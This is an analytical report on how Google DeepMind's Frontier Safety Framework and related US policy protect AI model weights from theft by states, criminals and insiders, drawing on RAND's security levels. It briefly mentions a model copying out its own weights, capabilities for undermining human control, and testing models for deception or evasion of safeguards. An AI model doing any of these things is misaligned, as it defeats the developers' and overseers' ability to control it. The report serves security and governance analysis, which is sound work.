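# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the defence of model weights against states

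## The framework and RAND's scale of attackers

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in its most advanced AI models, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyber attack. Google released the first version in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, in April 2026.

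Part of the framework concerns theft. A trained model is a very large file that a criminal group, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service might copy. For most of the dangerous capabilities it lists, Google therefore recommends how well a developer should guard that file, using a scale borrowed from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The scale runs from protection against an amateur with a few free days to protection against a state that puts a thousand specialists on the job for years.

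### What a thief gets

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that it uses to compute its answers. They are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, and RAND put the figure at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

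Weights are also easier to guard than the other parts of a model. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and many of her colleagues have to know it too. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most work with the model does not require reading all of them directly, so a developer can keep them behind narrow interfaces and watch for large transfers.

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of a developer's systems, defeats two kinds of safeguard. The developer monitors what users ask, suspends accounts and blocks known tricks for getting round the rules, but a thief runs the copy on other machines, where none of these protections exist. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train them further until the refusals disappear. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues for security on the grounds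 that a leak may allow the removal of any safeguard, and so give anyone who has the file access to the dangerous capability.

A developer also cannot recall model weights once they have leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

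### From capability tests to security levels

Google builds the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model could, without countermeasures, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 has CCLs for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), for cyber attacks, for large-scale manipulation of people, and for AI research itself, since a model could speed up the development of still more powerful ones. A model reaches the weapons CCL, for instance, if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

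Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model comes to each CCL. It tests again if a later version is so much more capable that the earlier reasoning about its risks may no longer hold. Since a model could cross a CCL between tests, Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan.

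Most such plans would combine deployment mitigations with security mitigations. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with the model as Google runs it, through refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. Security mitigations keep people from copying or altering the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the deployment mitigations, so the value of those mitigations depends on the security holding. Google relies on the same security to guard against a model copying out its own weights, though it concedes that RAND did not design its scale for that threat.

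Google recommends a security level for each CCL, based on RAND's scale. In version 3.1, these levels range from "Security Level 2+", which is Google's own addition, to the fourth of RAND's five levels.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, among them government security officials, staff of frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They first sorted attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by skill, staff, money, time and existing access. They then listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

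| Attacker class | Team and time | Budget for the operation | RAND's examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks | SL2 |
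| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
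| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

These definitions are still current. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on guarding research ideas, reproduces them from the 2024 report.

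SL1 should stop amateurs. A company gets much of this protection by using modern platforms and cloud providers. RAND considers SL1 reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It consists mainly of good industry practice applied without gaps, including keeping weights on servers and off laptops, requiring physical security keys for sensitive access, and having outsiders review the defences. RAND does not count insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

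SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A ransomware gang and a researcher with a grudge attack in quite different ways, and RAND groups them only because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. At this level, a developer has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or knows of a flaw in software that its maker has not discovered (a "zero-day"). The developer therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and adds a second, independent layer of security.

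SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services. Such services may hold many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge, so at this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and asks for four independent layers of defence.

SL5 concerns the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security, except when the model is serving users. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" the attacker, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

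### Where states enter

States first appear on RAND's scale at OC4, and the same states appear again at OC5 because RAND ranks operations rather than organisations. The most capable states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, using state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An OC5 operation may come from the same agency, and differs in how badly the state wants the target.

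A lab therefore cannot judge its danger from a list of hostile countries. A lab at SL4 has prepared for the 100-person, $10 million operation. If a state decides that the lab's weights are worth a top-priority effort, the lab may face ten times the staff and a hundred times the money, and RAND does not claim that SL4 would hold. Even against routine operations, SL4 is only likely to stop most attempts. RAND also points out that repetition helps the attacker: ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time.

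RAND's feasibility scores give some idea of how much an attacker's chances improve when an operation is a top priority. Each score stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation using a given method will succeed.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent hired by the company | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting past physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
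| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Direct access to zero-days in large numbers | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

Nine of the 38 methods get the lowest score for every class up to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's own text counts eight). Several of them have little to do with hacking in the usual sense, such as planting job candidates, pressuring the organisation and reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off. A company that spent its whole budget on software security would have done little about these, and RAND states that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

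The broad ordering of these numbers seems reliable enough, but the exact percentages do not. They describe attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, which Google is not. "Success" means that the method brought the attacker closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. Each score roughly marks the centre of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes. Secrecy is part of the problem. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an outsider who counts known incidents will underestimate the threat by an unknown amount.

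### Goals and benchmarks

Each security level has two parts, a goal and a benchmark. The goal specifies the attacker that the system should stop. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND's experts thought a system would need, at a minimum, to meet the goal.

The goal of SL4 is to thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. Its benchmark includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and certain to do severe harm to legitimate use. A lab that agreed with the sceptics could leave the limit out and still aim for the SL4 goal by other means.

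RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expects them to need correction over time. Their advantage is that an auditor can check them, for example by confirming that a required hardware limit is in place. A goal is much harder to check, because the only conclusive test is an attack by the adversary in question, and a successful OC5 operation might go unnoticed for years. Google aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles and expressly not with the benchmarks.

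It is uncertain how well the listed measures would achieve their goals, especially at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels waste a great deal of money and researchers' time if the first view is right, and no list of measures will keep weights safe from a sufficiently determined state if the second is. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between these views.

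"State-proof" therefore fits only SL5, the ability to withstand a top-priority theft attempt by the most capable states, which RAND thought out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, keeps RAND's meaning. However, most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. Protecting weights would be significantly harder for a lab whose own government runs operations against companies within its borders.

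Which of these attackers, then, does Google plan to stop, and could it stop the strongest of them alone?

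## Which security level the framework recommends, and how far it binds Google

Version 3.1 of the framework has five CCLs. Google recommends protection against states for only one of them, the full automation of AI research. The recommended level is SL4, which should stop most of states' routine operations. For the other four, Google recommends protection against criminals, insiders and other non-state attackers. It has never recommended SL5 for any capability.

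### The four versions compared

| Dangerous capability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to build weapons | CCLs for biology only, no security level | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Helping with cyber attacks | CCLs, no security level | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
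| Substantially speeding up AI research | CCL, no security level | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automating AI research | CCL, no security level | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Undermining human control | Not covered | CCLs, no security level | Illustrative CCLs, no security level | Tracked Capability Level, no security level |

As of 29 July 2026, the latest version of the framework listed by Google DeepMind was 3.1. Its Tracked Capability Levels mark capabilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. Google assigns no particular security level to them and judges whether the existing protection is adequate.

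Version 1.0 is hard to compare with the other versions. It used Google's own scale, from level 0 (ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication) to level 4, at which people generally cannot reach the weights. Google described level 4 as "approximately RAND L5", but did not say which capability called for which level and left that for future work. Google therefore made no promise of L5 from which it could later retreat.

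The level numbers may not match either. Version 1.0 cites RAND's 2023 interim paper, whereas later versions use the 2024 final report. In that first version, Google equated its level 1, the first step above ordinary practice, with L3. (A footnote mark follows the number, so copied text can read "L3.5".) If L3 meant the same as SL3, then nine months later Google was recommending less security for a model that could help cause mass casualties than the smallest upgrade on its old scale provided. Perhaps the two scales differ, Google matched them loosely, or it lowered its recommendation. No version of the framework explains which.

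The recommended security levels for AI research have not changed since version 2.0, but the definitions of the capabilities have. In version 1.0, a model reached the first research CCL if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, Google's example was doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and the definition included a model that "can or has been used" to do this. Since version 3.0, Google has given no number, and the model must already have been used to speed up progress substantially. Read literally, the framework now recommends SL3 only after the speed-up has happened. The alert threshold should give some warning, but Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the security it thinks may be needed will take time to build.

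### Google's reasons

For weapons, Google's reasoning starts with who would want the model. The people who gain most have low to medium resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to steal weights with the skill of an OC3 group, RAND's class for criminal syndicates and insiders. That is probably right, but they could get the weights without stealing them. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or an angry employee could post them online, and a weak actor would then only have to buy or download them. Google grants in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

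The argument also fits poorly with the level Google now recommends. Google raised the level from SL2 to 2+ to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which is roughly what RAND means by OC3, but it left the sentence that plays down OC3 groups almost unchanged.

In the table of recommendations, Google mentions states explicitly only in its reasoning on cyber attacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that greatly helps attackers, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that higher security, which would hinder innovation, is likely not warranted. Google assumes here that the rest of the world could cope with the theft, and does not claim that Security Level 2+ would keep a state out.

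Whether the bet is good depends a lot on timing. A thief can use the model at once, while a hospital or a power company may take months to repair its systems. But defenders might have had the same model for some time before the theft. Google gives no estimate of the harm or of the cost of preventing it. Google was also less confident in version 2.0, which called the net costs of exfiltration "relatively ambiguous".

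Google argues that harm from manipulation would build up slowly and that society could defend itself. It calls the manipulation CCL exploratory, and its argument is about as tentative.

Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, because a thief could use it to build stronger models. In version 3.0, Google added an argument against a higher level. It expects the speed-up to come from models integrated into workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. This argument is reasonable for a criminal gang but much less reassuring for a state with its own AI laboratories, and SL3 is not designed to stop states anyway.

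The framework recommends SL4 for a model that fully automates AI research. Google warns that an actor with "adequate computational resources" could use such a model to reach far more powerful capabilities quickly, and that this could be catastrophic without an effective defence. It wants exceptional security for such a model even if that substantially hinders innovation.

But the actors with adequate computational resources are mostly states and very large companies. For weapons, Google recommends a low level because those who would gain most are weak. The same reasoning applied to automated research leads to SL5, because those who would gain most are the strongest thieves in the world, and they could well make the weights a top priority. Google does not explain why it stops at SL4. RAND thought SL5 out of reach in 2024, so Google may have seen little point in recommending a level that nobody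 could meet, though this is a guess.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google takes SL2 as the baseline for its new level and gives examples of what a developer might add:

- teams that work only on insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments ("sandboxes") for processing untrusted inputs
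- staged attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including "advanced persistent threat" groups, the skilled and patient intruders who often work for states
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Google writes that the measures "may include" these, so none of them is required. At least one is probably not new, since elsewhere in version 3.1 Google lists background checks among the baseline controls it already uses against misuse by insiders. A developer at 2+ might rehearse attacks by state-linked groups, but the level is still meant to protect against non-state attackers.

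According to Google's footnote on SL3, that level may add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. At 2+, then, a single trusted employee may still be able to reach the weights alone. Google thus aims 2+ at much the same attackers as SL3, but with fewer defences.

The only reason Google gives in its change log for adding level 2+ is protection against non-state actors and insider threats. It did little to publicise the change. Google added a note on version 3.1 to its announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), but the note covers the Tracked Capability Levels and leaves out 2+.

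Google may have been following the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, developers set a security goal stating which attackers their security should stop, and these must include non-state outsiders and insiders. This closely matches 2+. But Google does not mention the Code in version 3.1, and version 3.0, which came out two months after the Code, still recommended plain SL2. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses both the Code and the new level without connecting them. The resemblance could simply reflect the industry's growing worry about insiders.

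### The acceptance rule

Google recommends each level as the minimum that frontier AI developers in general should apply, and adds that its own security may often exceed these minimums. It sets out its requirements for itself in a separate passage, which gives the rule for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

Under this rule, a model that has reached a CCL needs adequate security before Google will deem its risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". The inclusion of further development is a real strength, because a thief can steal a model that Google has never released. But Google can satisfy the security condition in any of three ways:

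```
(the weights have the recommended level of security) or
(Google otherwise judges the security adequate) or
(Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing
 the weights outweigh the risks)
```

Google's example of the second way is security that matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google also says it may adjust the recommended levels themselves, for instance if publicly available models can do much the same things under weaker security.

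Even the first way binds Google less than it appears to, because Google follows only RAND's goals and not the benchmarks. In version 3.1, Google says it may wait until a model reaches the capability to decide on specific measures, in light of the threats at that time. Waiting is sensible insofar as attackers' methods change, but it also means nobody can say today what Google would have to build to meet SL4.

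Google tightened the rule in one respect. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so Google could have accepted a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 uses a plain "if", but the words "otherwise assess" leave Google nearly as much room.

Google makes the decision internally. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, among them the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Outside law may make the framework somewhat more binding, although a regulator enforcing its text would also have to apply its exceptions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats the framework as showing how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations, and notes that Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document,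 as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose Google trains a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same total cost. Two rivals have similar models, and all three protect their models at SL3.

The model would probably have crossed an alert threshold before reaching the CCL. To judge how close it was, Google could use tests and records of how much AI was speeding up Google's own research. Once the model reaches the CCL, the framework recommends SL4 security, which Google does not have.

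So Google uses the second way of meeting the security condition. It compares its protection with that of the two rival models, finds that all three are at SL3, and judges its security adequate. The rule allows this, so Google may continue developing the model.

Google treats using the model to automate AI research separately, as an example of a "high-risk internal deployment". Before any such deployment, Google would have to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The measures could include monitoring the model and limiting what it can do, but none of them would stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights.

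Google would have fully complied with its framework while protecting the weights of an automated AI researcher at SL3, one level below its own recommendation. Each rival with a similar rule could justify SL3 by pointing to Google. If one rival moved up to SL4, Google would find SL3 harder to justify, but the rule does not specify whether Google must match the best-protected rival model or just any one of them.

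Google might well find SL3 inadequate, and its own warning about catastrophe would be a good reason to do so. But the framework leaves that choice to Google, at a time when the company would have the most to lose by stopping.

### What became of the promise to stop

In version 1.0, Google said that if a model's capabilities advanced faster than its protection, it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or else add protocols such as more precise tests. Google could choose between these measures, but it committed to "ensure models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations".

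In version 2.0, Google no longer committed to the result. It wrote that if readily available mitigations might not be enough, its response plan "may involve" a hold until it could apply adequate ones. In version 3.0, Google also dropped the sentence about a hold and set out the acceptance rule.

Google no longer says what it would do if a model failed the rule. The rule may imply a halt, since Google does not deem further development acceptable in that case. Google is more explicit about releases. In version 3.1, it says that an external deployment takes place only after the responsible body has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework has no equally plain sentence about training a model whose weights are poorly protected.

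The early promise was also weak because Google had not yet matched security levels to capabilities, so "appropriate" security could have meant almost anything. By the time Google specified a level, it no longer promised to wait until that level was in place.

### The argument that the whole field must act

Google defends this flexibility by arguing that one careful company achieves little alone. In 2025, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" because the social value of one developer's measures falls sharply if others do not take similar ones. A thief who cannot get into Google will try a competitor. In version 2.0, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in version 3.0, but in version 3.1 it still says that its recommendations will have limited social value unless the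 entire field applies them, and that SL4 in particular "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already public. RAND agrees that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. The argument is weaker when a rival's model is secured at SL3, because someone still has to steal it and might fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory at SL3 has a 30 per cent chance of losing its weights to a state, that better security would cut Google's chance to 5 per cent, and that the attempts are independent. With one equally capable rival, Google's extra security lowers the chance of at least one theft from 51 to about 34 per cent. With five such rivals, it lowers the chance only from 88 to 84 per cent. Google's argument is therefore strong if many companies can build the model in question, but rather weak if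 only two or three can. It hardly applies if Google is ahead of everyone, since a thief could not get an equally capable model elsewhere.

SL4 would also slow research. A company that accepts this might lose its lead to a less careful one, and the most capable model would then be easier to steal. Google does not make this argument in the framework, but it seems to have something similar in mind, since it repeatedly mentions the drawbacks for innovation.

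In 2025 Google DeepMind called for common industry standards, reasoning that if every developer's security matters, every developer should raise it. A company could equally conclude that it need not go first, and the acceptance rule leaves Google free to wait. A standard binding on all developers would remove the excuse for waiting, but Google cannot impose one on its competitors.

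## What Hassabis and Google say about hostile states and the role of government

A government could impose a common standard on every company that sells AI in its market. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time, asked the United States for something close to this in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). His proposal covers what models can do when a company releases them, but contains no plan for protecting them from theft.

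### The proposed standards body

Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably a few years away, and that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He wants a US body to test the most capable models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under a federal agency's supervision.

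The scheme would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks for a "Frontier-class" model and updates them as AI improves. Any organisation whose model meets them counts as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its weights. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
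3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. The labs would therefore be paying their own examiner, so the composition of the board matters. In the essay, Hassabis asks only that the board include independent experts and open-source representatives. He wants independent members to hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which is based on an interview with him. He also told Axios that he hoped the body would be at work "before year-end".

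In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze the most powerful models of Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". So he was asking for government to be more involved and more predictable.

### What the proposal leaves out

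Hassabis does not mention stolen weights in the essay. The closest he comes is a list of good practices that frontier labs would "be encouraged" to adopt, including "strong internal cybersecurity" and the vetting of key staff. He names no attacker that this security should stop, and he does not ask security services to help protect the labs or suggest that a government should run an AGI project. The tests that would later become compulsory examine the model, not the company's defences, so a lab with weak security could pass them.

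A hostile state can gain access to a dangerous model by opening an account under a false name, downloading the weights if the developer has published them, or stealing them. Testing before release helps with the first two, since the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back. It does not help against theft, and holding a model back might make theft more attractive because the state then has no easier way to get it. Testing could also create a second place to steal from if labs give the testers the weights. Hassabis does not specify whether labs would do so or would only give testers access to the model.

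Security would be fairly easy to add to the scheme. A body that controls access to the US market could require SL4 from every frontier lab with a model that automates AI research. That would largely solve the collective-action problem that Google describes. Hassabis may have left this out because it was too detailed for a short essay, or for other reasons.

### Objections to the standards body

One objection is that the body may never see models that a company uses only internally, because the review begins shortly before a release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that people have found the same gap in many earlier proposals for governing AI. The gap is especially bad where theft is concerned, because a model that can automate AI research is very valuable inside the company that built it, and the company may prefer to keep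 it there. Google's own framework handles this better, since its security condition also covers models still in development.

Hassabis partly answers this. He stressed to Axios that danger will come from the major labs' future proprietary models as well as from open ones, and a coordinated slowdown would presumably affect models still in development. But he does not explain how the body would learn that an unreleased model exists.

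Critics also argue that an industry body needs a proper regulator above it. The Securities and Exchange Commission fills that role for FINRA. Hassabis agrees that the body should be "federally overseen", but he does not name the overseer or describe its powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

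Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, points out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him as saying that "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." His objection is strong for the voluntary stage but weaker for the later stage, when a lab that failed the tests would lose access to the American market.

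Losing access to the American market is also the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign developers to take part, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't need American customers could ignore the body. A foreign intelligence service that wants Google's weights has even less reason to care about it, because it isn't seeking permission to sell a product.

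### What Hassabis has said about theft

Hassabis has talked about theft by states, but earlier and more briefly. In February 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he would stop foreign agents from stealing the weights and retraining the model for their own purposes. Hassabis replied that Google DeepMind was protected by Google's general defences, which he considered "best in class in the world corporately", and had a second layer of its own around its code. He felt "pretty good about that", but said one could never be complacent.

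Hassabis said that in "the next three, four, five years" Google DeepMind would also want air gaps, which would keep the protected systems disconnected from outside networks. He was also considering specially secured data centres and hardware. He thought all frontier labs should take such measures, because "rogue nation-states and other dangerous actors" would otherwise have a strong incentive to steal the weights.

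This is the clearest statement on the subject in his interviews and essay, and it goes further than the framework in one respect. An air gap is one of RAND's measures for SL5, so Hassabis expected to want at least part of SL5 between 2027 and 2029, while Google still recommends nothing above SL4. But he described a wish rather than a commitment, and an air gap alone does not amount to SL5. His confidence in Google's existing defences also rests on a comparison with other companies, which does not show that those defences could stop a state from stealing the weights.

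Patel then asked about the researchers who already had access to the weights, and about a process that would prevent any individual from taking them out. Hassabis said that only people who needed access had it, but that he had to balance restrictions against collaboration and the speed of progress. He thought models were only beginning to be at risk, and that access would need to be reconsidered as they became more capable. Google's framework now mentions measures against access by a lone employee only at SL3 and above.

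In these answers, Hassabis mentioned government only as a tester. He wanted outside researchers, including the British and American AI safety institutes, to be able to probe the models for weaknesses, and noted that this did not necessarily mean giving them the weights. He did not ask any government to help guard the weights, which he treated as the labs' job. When Patel asked who should control superhuman AI, Hassabis said the technology was bigger than any one company or industry, and hoped for international consensus and a discussion "at sort of the UN level". He was talking there about how society should use AI, which in his account governments help to decide.

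His later warnings mostly concern misuse. In June 2025 he told CNN that "a bad actor could repurpose those same technologies for a harmful end", and asked how society could keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting everyone else use them. Eadicicco and Stewart, in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*, also report that he wanted an international agreement on how people should use AI, which he admitted was "looking difficult" given the geopolitics at the time. Restricting access could include preventing theft, but he did not mention theft. He does not always mean theft when he names states, either. In the 2024 interview he separately asked how supporters of open-source AI would stop rogue states from repurposing models that anyone can download.

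### What Google would tell a government

Google gives governments a small part in the framework. In version 3.1, Google writes that it "may engage" outside parties, including governments, to inform how it develops and deploys its models. It goes a little further in a clause on disclosure, under which it "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if three conditions hold:

```
(Google assesses that a model has reached a CCL) and
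(the model poses an unmitigated and material risk
 to overall public safety) and
(sharing the information would help make
 frontier AI safer)
```

The information may include the model's characteristics, the results of Google's tests and its plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and Google's commercial interests. Google's examples do not include attempted thefts or weaknesses in its security, but they may not be exhaustive.

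The word "unmitigated" could exclude many cases from the clause. In the earlier hypothetical case, Google has a model that automates AI research and judges SL3 adequate because its rivals have nothing better. Google could then regard the risk as mitigated and conclude that the clause does not apply. The government might not learn about the model from Google, even though its intelligence services may know best which foreign services would try to steal it.

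In the clause, Google offers information to the authorities but does not describe any help it wants from them, such as warnings about planned attacks or checks on job applicants. This seems at odds with its description of the safety and security of frontier AI as "a global public good". Economists use that term for things that benefit everybody, whoever pays for them, and that private companies therefore tend to undersupply. The usual remedy is for governments to pay for the good or require it. Google instead calls on the industry to adopt the measures together.

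### Google's work for the Pentagon

Google cooperates with the US government on national security, but mainly as a supplier. In July 2025 it signed one of four contracts, each worth up to $200 million, under which AI companies build prototypes for the American military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that all four provide for a two-way exchange of data. This could in principle include warnings about foreign hackers, but the contracts are meant to give the armed forces new tools.

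In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and that Google will help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. More than 600 employees had urged the company to refuse. A spokesperson told NBC News that Google was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of suppliers, according to Geo News' *Google signs deal with Pentagon allowing use of its AI services* (2026).

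These terms concern how the government may use the models, and none of them covers the protection of weights. The full agreement may well do so, since classified work normally comes with security rules, but in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the papers on Google's classified work. If the Pentagon keeps a copy of the weights on its own machines, their safety also depends on the Pentagon's defences, but those defences would not protect the copies in Google's own data centres.

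### What has happened since July

The proposal quickly won support from the industry. TechCentral reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft called the essay "an important piece", Sam Altman of OpenAI signalled approval, and Elon Musk of xAI thought it a good starting point for discussion. Early in August, Nolan's newsletter reported that Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, so he now has less formal power to turn his views into company policy.

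The government adopted part of Hassabis's plan. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented a voluntary review scheme to Google and other leading companies, which agreed to it. As in his plan, developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release. But officials from several parts of the administration run the review, rather than an industry-funded body. The administration does not intend to publish the rules. The scheme appears to exclude open-weight models, which Hassabis wanted to include.

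An executive order from June gives the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and defends government systems, the power to decide which models count as frontier models. That power does not oblige the agency to defend the companies that make the models.

The review scheme comes closer to addressing theft than Hassabis's essay does. Nolan reports that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's own employees. This could make theft harder for up to 30 days, but a model may exist for months before the review, and its weights remain worth stealing afterwards. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, where the public could see and question it.

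On 29 September Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and leaders of five other companies. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* describes a one-page document with four layers of control: each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in outside auditors, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the process. The monitoring covers training, so it could include models that a company never releases. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors, whereas Hassabis wanted a common examiner.

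None of the four layers deals specifically with the theft of weights. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies should monitor their models for risks including cybersecurity, and the controls should also keep AI systems from unintentionally hacking into other systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which the government might later write into law. They could use those meetings to agree on a security level for model weights, but they have not committed to doing so.

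## Whether Google could protect its weights without the state

Google can improve its own security without waiting for an industry standard. How far it could get alone depends partly on how good its defences already are, and Google publishes little about that.

### What Google discloses

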